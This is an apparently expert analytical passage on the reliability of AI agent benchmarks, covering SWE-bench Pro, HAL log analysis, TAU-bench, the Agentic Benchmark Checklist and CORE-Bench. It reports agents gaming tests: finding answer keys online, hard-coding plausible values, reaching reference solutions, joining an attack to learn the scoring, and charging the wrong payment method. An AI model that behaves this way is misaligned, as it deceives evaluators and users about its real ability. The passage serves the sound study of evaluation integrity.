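The open-source projects use copyleft licences, which require anyone who distributes software based on the code to share it on the same terms. Scale expects this to discourage companies from training on the code, but it is only a legal deterrent. The startups' code gives stronger protection because it was never on the public web.

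In 2025 GPT-5 solved 23.1% of the public tasks and 14.9% of the private ones, while Claude Opus 4.1 solved 22.7% and 17.8%. Morph, a company that sells coding tools, copied newer figures from Scale's leaderboards on 14 September 2026. The four agents below all used the same scaffold, mini-swe-agent, on both sets. The margins on the gaps combine the published 95% margins and treat the two scores as independent:

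| Model | Public | Private | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 61.5% | 51.5% | 10.0 ± 6.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.9% | 47.1% | 4.8 ± 7.1 |
| Muse Spark | 55.0% | 44.7% | 10.3 ± 7.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.1% | 43.4% | 15.7 ± 7.0 |

Three of the four gaps are too large to be due to chance, but they don't show how much of the public score comes from contamination or tuning, because the private tasks may be harder. Scale didn't match the difficulty of the two sets, whereas Zhang, Da and colleagues did so for GSM1k.

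Differences between the models' gaps are more informative, because harder tasks should lower every model's score. GPT-5.4 lost 11 points more than Claude Opus 4.6 and fell from second place among these four to last. It may have benefited more from familiar code. But the evidence is weak, because the margin of error on this difference is about 10 points and the comparison is between the models with the largest and smallest gaps in the table.

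The 858 held-out tasks would give a fairer comparison because they come from the same kind of project as the public ones, so a drop in scores on them would be harder to attribute to unusual code. Scale is keeping them for checks of this kind but doesn't publish the results.

Larger gaps in Morph's table are misleading. It pairs a private score of 14.9% for GPT-5 with a public score of 41.8%, a gap of 27 points. Scale's own 2025 comparison gave a public score of 23.1%. Scale has since listed a public run with high reasoning effort, and its runs also differ in how many steps an agent may take and how much money it may spend. Most of the 27-point gap probably comes from these different settings.

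The newest models are missing from both of Scale's leaderboards. Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, has a developer-reported score of 89.9% on SWE-bench Pro but no score on the private test set.

### Errors that outsiders can't find

Secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding faulty tasks, which can be a serious problem. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro in February 2026 but withdrew its recommendation that July, after checking the benchmark's 731 public tasks. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of them are broken.

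An automated filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents then examined the code and ran the tests, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks. Separately, five software engineers looked at each suspicious task, and their reviews found 249 broken ones. Some tests failed correct programs because they required details that weren't in the instructions. Others were so lenient that unfinished programs passed.

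The audit also casts doubt on the highest public scores. By either count, at least 23% of the tasks are broken for reasons other than lenient tests. An agent that failed all of these would score at most about 77%, yet the best scores are above 80%. Some agents may have guessed the missing details, and others may have known the original code from training or found it during the test. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

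Only Scale and its partners can check the 276 private tasks this way. Scale made them using the same process, so they may well have similar faults, and broken tests could account for part of the gap between public and private scores. Scale released a new public version with 642 validated tasks in September 2026.

Owners of held-out test sets can look for errors without publishing the tasks. The ARC Prize Foundation does this by having people play every game. Trashchenkov looks for tasks that all the agents fail in the same way. In one held-out case, three agents named the same section of a network as faulty, and the scoring program marked them all wrong even though they were right. The program had wrongly calculated which sensors would detect the fault. The benchmark's automatic checks missed this because the reference solver used the same code and had the same error.

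This method works only while agents solve most of the tasks. On a very hard benchmark, every agent may fail a task just because it is difficult, so someone has to work out the answer independently. Outsiders also have to trust the owner to do the checking. A published generator reduces the need for trust, since others can test it with their own seeds.

### Small sets give noisy scores

Good hidden tasks are expensive to write and quickly lose their value if they leak, so held-out sets tend to be small, which makes their scores less precise. SWE-bench Pro's private scores have margins of error of about 6 points either way, compared with 3 or 4 for its public scores. On the power-systems test, Codex gave a physically workable answer in all 41 held-out cases, but the Wilson interval for its success rate runs from 91% to 100%.

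A generator can produce as many cases as the owner wants to pay agents to solve. But ten versions of one relay problem tell us less than ten different problems, because an agent that knows the method will probably solve all ten versions. More cases make the score on those 41 kinds of task more precise, but they don't show how the agent would do on a new kind.

### Model providers, owners and funders

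Most leading models run only on their providers' servers, so a benchmark's owner has to send the hidden tasks to the company whose model is being tested. Many providers promise not to train on such requests, but the owner can't verify this. The same applies to SWE-bench Pro's private code.

The ARC Prize Foundation accepts this risk for its 55 semi-private games and keeps the other 55, the fully private set, away from providers. Competition entrants submit their programs, so the fully private games don't have to leave the test system. This protects those games, but the foundation can't use them to test the leading commercial models. Test owners can avoid the problem with open-weight models, which they can download and run themselves. They can also generate new cases from a private seed for every round, so a leak affects only cases already used.

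A benchmark's owner or funder may also have access to the problems. Such access caused a dispute over FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems, compared with about 2% for earlier models. Epoch then disclosed that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions, under a verbal agreement not to train on them. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about OpenAI's role.

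OpenAI's access to the problems doesn't prove that it misused them. The released version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch tested it in April 2025, but OpenAI's earlier test had used a different version of the model, more computing power and a different selection of problems. The dispute was hard to settle because outsiders couldn't compare o3's results on problems OpenAI had seen with those on problems it hadn't. Epoch admitted that it should have been more open and arranged to withhold the solutions to 50 problems from OpenAI, which makes that comparison possible for later models.

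Scale has a similar conflict of interest. Meta bought 49% of the company in 2025, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 leads both the public and the private SWE-bench Pro leaderboards. Outsiders cannot rule out that Meta saw the private tasks, though neither fact is evidence that it did.

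## Shortcuts in agent tests and how logs expose them

An agent can score points even on a held-out task without doing the work, for example by finding the answer on a website or making up a number that happens to pass the tests. A grader can also mark an agent wrong when the agent did do the work. The score alone doesn't reveal either error, so evaluators have to read the agents' logs.

HAL's rollouts produced about 2.5 billion tokens of logs, far more than people can read. Kapoor and colleagues used a language model to read some of the logs and checked samples of its output by hand.

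### How HAL's log analysis works

The team used Docent, a tool that searches agent logs with the help of language models. The analysis had six steps:

1. The team removed redundant entries from the logs and loaded them into Docent.
2. For each benchmark, it wrote simple questions about six kinds of behaviour: breaking instructions, misusing tools, running into barriers in the environment, recovering from errors, checking results and taking shortcuts.
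3. It refined each question over several rounds into a rubric, which here means a written rule for when to flag a run. One rubric for AssistantBench flags an agent that repeats a failed action without changing its approach. In one such run, the agent tried to close a pop-up three times with the same click.
4. GPT-5 read the logs and flagged the runs that matched each rubric.
5. For three of the rubrics, researchers read a sample of the flagged runs and judged whether the flags were right.
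6. The team compared how often each flag appeared in successful and failed runs.

The main analysis covers 1,634 transcripts, each the log of one rollout. They come from 36 model-scaffold pairs on AssistantBench, SciCode and CORE-Bench.

Precision, the share of flags that the human readers confirmed, was 0.87 for 49 flags about broken instructions on AssistantBench, 0.94 for 36 similar flags on TAU-bench, and 1.00 for 31 flags about checking results on CORE-Bench. These samples are small. Even with 31 correct flags out of 31, the lower bound of the Wilson interval is 0.89.

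Precision doesn't measure how many cases the model missed. Counting those is much harder, because someone has to read long transcripts without flags showing where to look. Also, none of the three rubrics that the team checked was for detecting shortcuts. HAL's logs are therefore good evidence that shortcuts happen, but not of how common they are.

### What the HAL logs revealed

In eight cases, all on AssistantBench, agents found the benchmark's answers online. The answers were in a copy of the dataset on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data, or in papers on the preprint server arXiv. Each of the 12 model configurations attempted 33 tasks, so this happened in about 2% of attempts. The effect on scores was even smaller, because some agents found an answer and didn't use it. GPT-4.1, for example, saw one in a summary of a paper and continued the task without using it.

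To pass the tests on SciCode and CORE-Bench, some agents wrote plausible values into their code instead of calculating them. In one SciCode task, Gemini 2.0 Flash had to calculate a physical quantity over a range of settings but returned a grid of zeros. Kapoor and colleagues give examples of this behaviour but no count.

They did count how often two other problems appeared:

| Benchmark | Broke an instruction: failed runs | Successful runs | Met a barrier: failed runs | Successful runs |
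|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench | 67% | 45% | 56% | 2% |
| SciCode | 11% | 0% | 44% | 28% |
| CORE-Bench | 63% | 28% | 40% | 11% |

Agents broke an instruction in over 60% of failures on AssistantBench and CORE-Bench. On these two benchmarks and SciCode, they ran into a barrier, such as a crashed browser or a missing software package, in roughly 40% or more of failures. Agents rarely solve a whole SciCode problem, so the team counted a SciCode run as successful if the agent solved any part of the problem.

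Many successful runs had the same problems, so fixing them would not turn 60% or 40% of failures into successes. On AssistantBench, the rubric for instructions flags answers that the agent gave without evidence, which can still be right. On CORE-Bench, it flags reports in the wrong format, which should usually fail. It still flagged 28% of successful runs, which suggests that either the grader tolerates some format errors or some of the flags are wrong.

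The contrast between 56% and 2% in the AssistantBench barrier figures mostly follows from the rubric's definition. The rubric flags only runs that ended without an answer, and such runs can hardly succeed.

To learn whether a fault caused a failure, researchers would have to return the agent and its environment to the moment of the fault, correct it and continue the run. Kapoor and colleagues could not afford to do this. Their finding that agents were 13% to 87% more likely to succeed when they checked their own results does not establish cause either. Checking may help, but it may also be easier to do on easy tasks.

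### Test examples in a TAU-bench scaffold

Docent also exposed the leak in the TAU-bench scaffold that the HAL team discarded. The scaffold, called Few Shot, puts worked examples into the prompt to show the model how to handle customers' requests, and the file of examples contained tasks from the test. Kapoor and colleagues had already spent about $1,000 on the runs. They would not have noticed the leak from the scores, because such a leak makes an agent look better.

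The discarded runs still contained mistakes that an accuracy score doesn't show. One agent refunded a customer $200 instead of $100. Claude Opus 4.1 charged $2,010 to the wrong payment method for a customer with a budget of $1,000. A benchmark scores these runs zero, the same as runs in which the agent declines to act, though an airline would much prefer the refusal.

The TAU-bench leak seems to have been an accident by the benchmark's designers. On Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, a company had stored solutions inside the agent it entered on the leaderboard. The Terminal-Bench team removed the agent for this reason, and the company apologized.

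### Sound work that graders mark wrong

TAU-bench's airline tasks also had faults that made agents look worse than they were. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) examined the logs of 13 agents on the 50 tasks. They looked for tasks that almost every agent failed and tasks on which the more capable agents did worse. Two language models, which were not shown the score, read each log alongside the expected answer and judged whether the grader should have accepted the result. The researchers then checked every task themselves.

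Half of the tasks were flawed. In nine, the expected answer contradicted the airline policy the agent had to follow. Eight gave ambiguous instructions to the simulated customer, and another eight had errors in the database or the grading. Without these 25 tasks, the average pass^5 score, the share of tasks solved in all five attempts, rose from 20.8% to 40.0%.

Those averages imply that agents almost never solved a flawed task reliably. A score of 20.8% on all 50 tasks equals 10.4 tasks, and 40.0% on the 25 sound tasks equals 10, which leaves 0.4 for the 25 flawed ones. This is partly because the search for flaws started with tasks that nearly all agents failed. The manual check is stronger evidence that the tasks are flawed, as is the fact that another group had already found many of the same errors.

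Benchmarks other than TAU-bench have also had faulty tasks. In May 2026, Terminal-Bench (2026) released corrections to 28 of its 89 tasks, and Claude Opus 4.6's score in Claude Code rose by 12.1%. Overly strict grading also lowered scores on CORE-Bench.

### Shortcuts by newer models

*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,810 passing runs on five benchmarks by newer models than those in HAL. The researchers work at Scale AI, which built SWE-bench Pro. One language model judged whether each pass was legitimate, and a second looked for evidence against that verdict. If the two disagreed, another model decided. The team counted a violation only if the log showed what the agent did, that it acted knowingly, and that the action affected or was meant to affect the grade.

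These are the shares of passed SWE-bench Pro tasks with a confirmed violation:

| Model | Tasks compared | Tasks with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 49 | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 104 | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0% |

Most violations involved access to a reference solution. Luo and colleagues don't conclude that the newest models are better behaved, because the test setups differed and some may have made solutions easier to reach. Violation rates also vary by benchmark. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was 13% on Terminal-Bench 2.1.

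A model with a high violation rate may still be able to solve the tasks without violations. Claude Opus 4.7 passed the same 49 tasks as Claude Fable 5, mostly without a violation, so Fable 5 could probably have solved many of them without one too, though its passes aren't good evidence of that.

Kirgis and colleagues argue against counting a successful shortcut as a success, because a benchmark is supposed to predict how an agent will do elsewhere. Some people would count it, since results are what matter in practice. Kirgis and colleagues' argument is strong when the shortcut depends on an answer key, because a company with a new software fault has no key for the agent to find.

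The objection that language models also make mistakes as judges is harder to answer. Kirgis and colleagues argue that spotting one kind of behaviour in a log is much easier than carrying out a long task, and cheaper than running more tests. A check by Luo and colleagues gives this some support. Two of the researchers labelled 39 runs by hand and agreed on 31, and the automated verdicts matched all 31. But this comparison leaves out the eight runs on which the two researchers disagreed, which were probably the hardest to judge.

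Other evaluators keep people involved for this reason. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, searched its old evaluation logs with a similar tool and had people confirm every case of successful cheating it reported. In *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, language models audit every leaderboard run, and a person checks each finding against the agent's commands. The audit does not require an agent to have stated its intention, because some models reveal much more of their reasoning than others.

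An agent's reasoning, where available, can help explain its behaviour. The evaluation group METR (2026) and Redwood Research investigated a July 2026 attack by OpenAI agents on Hugging Face. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents' most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how their test was scored.

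### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

Log analysis finds faults after someone has paid for the runs. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, wrote a three-part checklist to help designers find them earlier. They drew on 17 widely used benchmarks, earlier reports of faults and their own experience.

Task validity means that an agent can succeed at a task if and only if it has the ability the task is meant to test. TAU-bench Airline fails this condition because an agent that does nothing passes 38% of its tasks. In those tasks, the customer asks for something the rules forbid, so the correct outcome is an unchanged database. An agent based on GPT-4o scored lower, at 35%.

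Outcome validity means that the grader accepts an attempt if and only if the agent has completed the task. KernelBench, which tests programs for graphics processors, runs each program on random numbers but always arranges them in the same shape and memory layout. A program that would fail on other shapes or layouts can therefore pass.

Under the reporting part, designers should disclose known weaknesses, estimate their effect and compare agents with suitable baselines. Including a do-nothing agent as a baseline in TAU-bench's published results would have made the benchmark's problem obvious.

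Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had faults in task validity, seven had faults in outcome validity, and all ten fell short on reporting. The team then measured the effects of some faults, including one in CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark that it used as a case study:

| Benchmark | Fault | Error in scores |
|---|---|---|
| TAU-bench Airline | Doing nothing passes the impossible tasks | 38 points too high |
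| CVE-Bench | One check accepts attacks that didn't work | 32.5 points too high |
| KernelBench | The tests cover too few kinds of input | About 31 points too high |
| WebArena | Lenient matching of answers and an untested LLM judge | 1.4 to 5.2 points too high |
| OSWorld, Chrome tasks | Websites changed after the benchmark's release | 28 points too low |

The TAU-bench figure is the score of an agent with no ability. A capable agent's score is inflated less, because it may refuse the forbidden requests for the right reason.

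A checklist can't anticipate every weakness. In 2026 a team from Berkeley reached perfect or near-perfect scores on several major benchmarks without solving any tasks, according to Buntz (2026) in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks*. The team's paper, *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026), proposes that designers use an automated auditor to look for such flaws before agents find them.

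Designers also need to test their repairs with new runs. Luo and colleagues found that closing off one route to a protected answer can leave another open. In one task from the Agents' Last Exam benchmark, three models all passed by finding reference material online. After the repair, the same models made nine new attempts. Only one attempt passed, and the judges found that the model had done the work.

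## Rerunning a paper's own code with CORE-Bench

In September 2024 the best agent solved about a fifth of the hardest tasks in CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can rerun the code behind published papers. By December 2025 the best agent solved nearly all of them. Better models, better scaffolds and corrected grading contributed to the rise. The rise also exposed so many faulty tasks that researchers had to rebuild the benchmark.

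Rerunning a paper's code is often difficult. Siegel and colleagues cite a 2022 challenge in which researchers tried to reproduce 28 machine-learning papers that came with code and data. The researchers fully reproduced only 18, and failed on six even after talking to the papers' authors.

### How the tasks are made

Checking whether a single paper's code runs can take hours, so Siegel and colleagues started from code they expected to work. They took it from CodeOcean, a website where researchers post "capsules" that combine a paper's code and data with the software it needs. The team chose 90 of 5,090 capsules: 37 from computer science, 28 from social science and 25 from medicine. All 90 use Python or R, include a README with instructions, and finish running within 45 minutes. The team rejected capsules whose results changed between runs, such as one that gave a probability of 0.42 in the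 first run and 0.78 in the second.

The team then wrote 181 questions about the capsules' output, between one and eight for each paper. An answer might be a model's accuracy, a correlation shown in a plot or the label of an axis. The team intended the questions to be answerable only by running the code. Each paper has at least one question that is hard to guess, such as one whose answer is a decimal number. An agent passes only if it answers all of a paper's questions correctly.

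The questions are the same at all three levels of difficulty:

| Level | What the agent receives | What it must do |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | The output of a successful run | Find the answers |
| Medium | The code, instructions and a Dockerfile, which specifies the software environment | Run the given command and find the answers |
| Hard | The code, the data and the README | Install the software, work out the command, run it and find the answers |

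Some code gives slightly different results each time, for example because it uses random numbers. To allow for this, the team ran each capsule three times and calculated a 95% prediction interval, the range in which the result of another run should fall:

x̄ ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n)

Here x̄ is the mean of the runs, s is their standard deviation, n is the number of runs, and t is 4.30 for three runs. If the runs gave 0.80, 0.81 and 0.82, then x̄ is 0.81 and s is 0.01, and the grader accepts anything from about 0.76 to 0.86. The interval is wide because three runs give little evidence of how much a result varies. Only 17 of the 181 questions have answers that change between runs. For the others s is zero, so the interval shrinks to a single number, which later caused grading errors.

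### A Hard task that GPT-4o failed

One Hard task uses code that simulates how something such as an epidemic spreads through a network. Siegel and colleagues describe how an agent based on GPT-4o approached it:

1. The agent read the README and the main program, `epidemic.py`.
2. It looked for a list of required software packages, but the capsule had none.
3. It installed two common packages and ran the program, which stopped because a package called network-diffusion was missing.
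4. It found this package online and installed version 0.14.4.
5. The program stopped again. It needed a component called `MultiSpreading`, which version 0.6 of the package had and version 0.14.4 did not.
6. The agent realized that it might need an older version and searched the web for the right one, but it reached its $4 spending limit before finding it.

The agent also looked for the capsule on CodeOcean's website and tried to create an account there. It failed only because its browser could not run JavaScript. The team has since blocked the website in the benchmark's harness.

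### The first scores

Siegel and colleagues tested two scaffolds. AutoGPT was a general-purpose agent. CORE-Agent was a version of AutoGPT with a few additions for this benchmark, including a check on the format of the answer file and a hint to install the required packages before running anything. These are the results on the 45 test papers:

| Scaffold and model | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
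| CORE-Agent, GPT-4o | 60.0% | 57.8% | 21.5% |
| CORE-Agent, GPT-4o mini | 44.4% | 32.6% | 16.3% |
| AutoGPT, GPT-4o | 35.6% | 37.8% | 6.7% |
| AutoGPT, GPT-4o mini | 8.9% | 2.2% | 2.2% |

The additions tripled GPT-4o's score on Hard. They took a few person-days and produced a stronger agent than one the team had built from scratch, according to the team's launch post, *Can AI automate computational reproducibility?* (2024). The team based the hints on failures on the 45 development papers, so the gain carried over to papers it had not used for tuning.

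On the development papers, raising the spending limit from $4 to $10 per task increased GPT-4o's accuracy on Hard only from 26% to 31%, because an agent that was stuck on a package usually stayed stuck. The agent also had trouble reading figures. On Easy, where it didn't have to run any code, CORE-Agent with GPT-4o answered 88% of the questions about text correctly but only 59% of those about images.

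For HAL, the team built CORE-Agent on a different software library that made it easier to swap models. Kapoor and colleagues found that it beat the HAL Generalist scaffold in nine of 12 comparisons on Hard. Before the end of November 2025, the highest score was 51%, by Claude Opus 4.1 in CORE-Agent. Princeton University's leaderboard page, *CORE-Bench Hard*, lists two scores for GPT-5, the higher of which is 27%.

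### Why the score jumped to 95%

Claude Opus 4.5 at first looked like a step backwards, with 42% in CORE-Agent. The researcher Nicholas Carlini then ran it in Claude Code, where it scored 78%, and told the HAL team that some of the remaining failures were grading errors. The team spent three days checking his results. Its note of 3 December 2025, *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, gives a corrected score of 95% and compares four models in the two scaffolds, using automatic grading:

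| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |

The new model's effect depended on the scaffold. Replacing Opus 4.1 with Opus 4.5 lowered the score by 9 points in CORE-Agent and raised it by 36 points in Claude Code. The scaffold's effect likewise depended on the model. Each score comes from one run on 45 tasks, so the 9-point differences (four tasks) could be chance, but the 36-point differences (16 tasks) are much too large to be.

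The HAL team was unsure why Opus 4.5 did so much better in Claude Code. Anthropic may have tuned its newer models to work in its own scaffold, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may have helped weaker models and hindered stronger ones. If Anthropic did tune its models this way, companies that build scaffolds for other companies' models are at a disadvantage, because they can't train the model to suit the scaffold.

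Grading corrections raised Opus 4.5's score from 78% to 95%. The team accepted its answers on eight tasks where the grading had been too strict. Some answers differed from the expected number only in the last decimal places, which the zero-width intervals did not allow, and others came from a valid reading of an unclear question. The team also removed one task because its dataset was no longer online. The published counts are off by one. Adding eight corrections to 35 automatic passes gives 43, but two failures among 44 tasks leave 42 passes. One of the eight tasks may already have counted as a pass.

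The scaffold accounts for about 36 of the 53 points between 42% and 95%, and the grading for about 18, allowing for rounding. The leaderboard shows a corrected score only for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code. Other agents might also gain from regrading, so it would be unfair to compare their automatic scores with that agent's 95%.

These errors had gone unnoticed for over a year because early agents rarely got far enough to trigger them. If an agent can't install the software, for example, it never submits an answer that could be graded incorrectly.

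### Faults in 31 of the 45 tasks

The HAL team's manual check covered one agent's answers. Nadgir and colleagues then examined every task in CORE-Bench Hard. They used language models to search the logs of the best agents, and they read the logs of all failed attempts and all flagged ones themselves. They found errors in 15 tasks and shortcuts in 20, with four tasks in both groups:

| Fault | Tasks | Example |
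|---|---|---|
| Wrong expected answer | 1 | The question asks for the highest value on an axis, but the answer key has the lowest |
| Unclear or mistaken question | 3 | The question asks for accuracy on a test dataset without saying which one |
| Grading error | 7 | The agent reports the full number from a text file, but the key has the rounded number from a figure |
| Impossible task | 4 | The code needs a dataset that is no longer online |
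| Shortcut | 20 | The agent can get the answer by counting rows in a file that came with the paper |

Another shortcut worked on a question that asked for the label of the blue line in a plot. The plotting software assigns colours in a standard order, so an agent could work out the label without drawing the plot. The team did not object when an agent ran only the code that produced the answer, since the agent still had to make that code work.

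Three test runs did not detect every unstable result. One question had the same answer all three times, but several agents then failed it without any visible mistake. The team ran the code twice more and found that the answer could change.

To make version 1.1, the team removed 16 tasks, corrected 15 and added 10, leaving 39. It also made the grader accept unrounded numbers, tiny numerical differences and, for some questions, more than one answer.

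The best agents still did extremely well on the new benchmark. Claude Opus 4.6 in CORE-Agent solved all 39 tasks, and five agents based on OpenAI models solved 38. This is good evidence that shortcuts were not the main reason for high scores on the original benchmark. The new one may still have shortcuts, and the team expects to find more faults.

Version 1.1 also casts doubt on how much of the December jump came from Claude Code itself. On the new version, Opus 4.5 scored 82% in CORE-Agent and 90% in Claude Code, so the gap shrank from 36 points to 8, or three tasks. The new tasks, more lenient grading and different settings could each account for some of this change. The original 42% may have been an unusually poor measure of what Opus 4.5 could do in CORE-Agent.

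### Papers from other fields

High scores could still depend on the three fields that agent developers had seen, so Nadgir and colleagues made CORE-Bench OOD ("out of distribution"). It has ten tasks from engineering, five from physics, two from economics and two from computer science. The first 30 OOD tasks date from the same time as the original benchmark, so CORE-Bench OOD may have grown out of a private test set that the HAL team had planned to use once an agent passed 80%.

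The team ran 12 agents on it, all OpenAI models in Codex CLI. Each agent solved at least 16 of the 19 tasks, and two solved all 19. Their average accuracy was 91%, compared with 94% on version 1.1, so their ability carried over to the new fields with little or no loss.

This is a weaker test of overfitting than it might seem, because Codex CLI is a general coding scaffold not built for CORE-Bench. An agent with instructions written for the benchmark, such as CORE-Agent, would be a better test, but the published OOD scores don't include one. The team also removed five tasks and regraded one after looking at the tasks the same 12 agents had failed. The changes were justified if those tasks were faulty, but checking only failures for errors can raise the scores and never lower them.

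The paper describes the top five agents on each version as statistically indistinguishable. Its test is unusually lenient because it uses the square root of the number of tasks in place of the number itself, as if version 1.1 had about six tasks and OOD about four. The first and fifth agents would have had to differ by more than 12 points on version 1.1, or 29 points on OOD, to count as different. They differed by 3 and 11 points. Using the full number of tasks would lower the thresholds to about 5 and 14 points, so the conclusion holds, but with so few tasks the test could easily miss a moderate difference in ability.

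### What the scaffold changes

To find out why scaffolds matter so much (GPT-5.4 scored 51% in CORE-Agent and 95% in Codex CLI), Nadgir and colleagues compared GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 in several of them, including OpenCode, an open-source coding scaffold. A language model sorted the 56 failures by cause:

| Cause | Claude Code | Codex CLI | OpenCode | CORE-Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
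| Wrong quantity or calculation | 2 | 2 | 0 | 14 |
| Ran out of time | 5 | 0 | 9 | 3 |
| Gave up | 0 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| Could not install software | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Fell back on an image or the web | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Rounding or format | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Failures / attempts | 7 / 78 | 3 / 78 | 20 / 117 | 26 / 117 |

Agents with the same accuracy could fail on different tasks. Opus 4.5 scored 82% in both CORE-Agent and OpenCode, but the results differed on 12 of the 39 tasks. If someone could pick the right scaffold for each task, Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 would both score 100%. Some of the difference between scaffolds is probably luck, because each agent ran only once. Three runs in a single scaffold would also solve more tasks between them than one run.

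One task, which uses a program that sorts data into classes, shows how the failures arise. In Codex CLI, GPT-5.4 ran the program, which crashed because the path to its folder was too long for a connection between two processes. The model identified the cause, changed one setting and got the right answer. In CORE-Agent, the same model found an empty data folder because the links to the data pointed to the wrong place. It searched the web for the paper's results and submitted a number from a different experiment. Opus 4.6 repaired the same broken links in CORE-Agent and passed. GPT-5.4 also found outdated links in another task it failed in CORE-Agent, so a faulty setup may explain part of its 51%.

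The team found that agents reached a correct answer in 95.2% of the 269 cases where they made targeted fixes to the paper's code, and in 67.8% of the 59 cases where they rewrote it from scratch. Codex CLI used targeted fixes 82% of the time, compared with 49% for CORE-Agent.

An agent may resort to rewriting because a task is hard, which would make rewriting look worse than it is. The team partly addressed this by looking at the 26 papers on which agents had tried both approaches. The rates barely changed, at 96% for fixing the code and 68% for rewriting it, so the difficulty of the paper is an unlikely explanation for the gap. But some agents may have started to rewrite only after their fixes had failed, so the figures don't show that forbidding rewrites would raise accuracy.

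The comparison is also weakened by unequal time limits. CORE-Agent had five hours for each task, while the other scaffolds had 45 minutes but more retries. Five of Claude Code's seven failures were timeouts, and in at least one of these Opus 4.6 had already calculated the right answer. Opus 4.6's perfect score in CORE-Agent, compared with 92% in Claude Code, may therefore reflect the longer time limit. GPT-5.4 did much worse in CORE-Agent despite the extra time, so the limit can't explain its results.

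Even updating a scaffold can greatly change a model's accuracy. GPT-5.1's accuracy was about 40% higher in version 0.122 of Codex CLI than in version 0.130.0, where it ran about two-thirds as many commands.

### Accurate agents that expect to fail

Nadgir and colleagues also ran five OpenAI models in Codex CLI five more times each and applied some of the reliability measures that Rabanser and colleagues developed. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was in its answer. The agents succeeded in 93% of the runs but reported an average confidence of 32.1%.

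The agents' reported confidence fell as the number of failed commands rose, but that number had no relationship to whether the final answer was right. Errors are a normal part of getting old code to run, and a good agent fixes them. A user who rechecked every answer with low reported confidence would recheck many correct ones.

None of the agents was clearly better than chance at telling its correct answers from its wrong ones. This finding is less certain than the finding that the agents were underconfident, because a 93% success rate over about 975 runs leaves fewer than 70 failures, or roughly 14 per agent, and many of these are probably repeated failures on the same task.

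The most accurate agent also gave the most consistent results, as one would expect when accuracy is this high.

### Do agents save people time?

A benchmark score doesn't show whether an agent helps a researcher. Nadgir and colleagues therefore ran a small randomised study with 20 papers that are not in CORE-Bench. Ten were award-winning machine-learning papers and ten were social-science papers from the Institute for Replication, an organisation that checks published research. For each paper, the team chose one result to reproduce.

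Five of the study's authors acted as evaluators. Each attempted ten papers, five with GPT-5.4 in Codex CLI and five without any generative AI, for a total of 50 sessions. Every paper had at least one session of each kind. No evaluator attempted a paper they had helped select. Each session was limited to three hours.

The team estimated the agent's effect on time with this model:

log(duration) = α + β × manual + paper effect + evaluator effect + error

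"Manual" is 1 for a session without AI and 0 for one with the agent. The paper and evaluator effects account for differences in how long papers take and how fast people work. The estimate of β was 0.7485, and e^0.7485 is 2.11, so manual sessions lasted about 2.11 times as long as sessions with the agent. The reported standard error implies a 95% interval of roughly 1.6 to 2.8 for this ratio.

The true ratio is probably higher, because five manual sessions hit the three-hour limit and no session with the agent did. The durations also include time the evaluator spent waiting. The agent did all the work after the evaluator started it in 19 of its 25 sessions, so the saving in human attention was probably greater than the saving in time.

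The agent did not clearly make the results more accurate:

| Outcome | With the agent | Manual |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 15 | 11 |
| Within the accepted range | 3 | 4 |
| Failure | 7 | 10 |

Half of the failed manual sessions ran out of time. Of the 20 manual sessions that finished, 15 (75%) reproduced the result, compared with 72% of the sessions with the agent. A failure was not always a mistake, because the team didn't know in advance whether every result was reproducible and had deliberately included two papers that earlier checkers could not reproduce perfectly.

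Evaluators found the agent most useful for setting up software, which they mentioned in all 25 sessions. In one session, the agent calculated that training 40 models would take more than ten days and asked what to do. The agent and the evaluator agreed to use models the paper's authors had already trained. In another session, the agent lost more than half an hour because it ignored the README's advice on which version of R to use.

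The study has serious limits. The evaluators knew when they were using an agent, and they had co-written the paper, so they might have wanted the agent to do well. All five had master's degrees in data science, so the results may not apply to people with less experience of such work. The papers they worked on had public code and data and needed less than about 45 minutes of computing time. The study also didn't measure what people learn about a paper by working through its code themselves, which is sometimes the reason for doing it.

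### Is a saturated benchmark still worth running?

When the best agents all score close to 100%, benchmark designers usually retire the test and build a harder one. Nadgir and colleagues argue that this wastes information, because agents with nearly equal accuracy can still differ in other ways.

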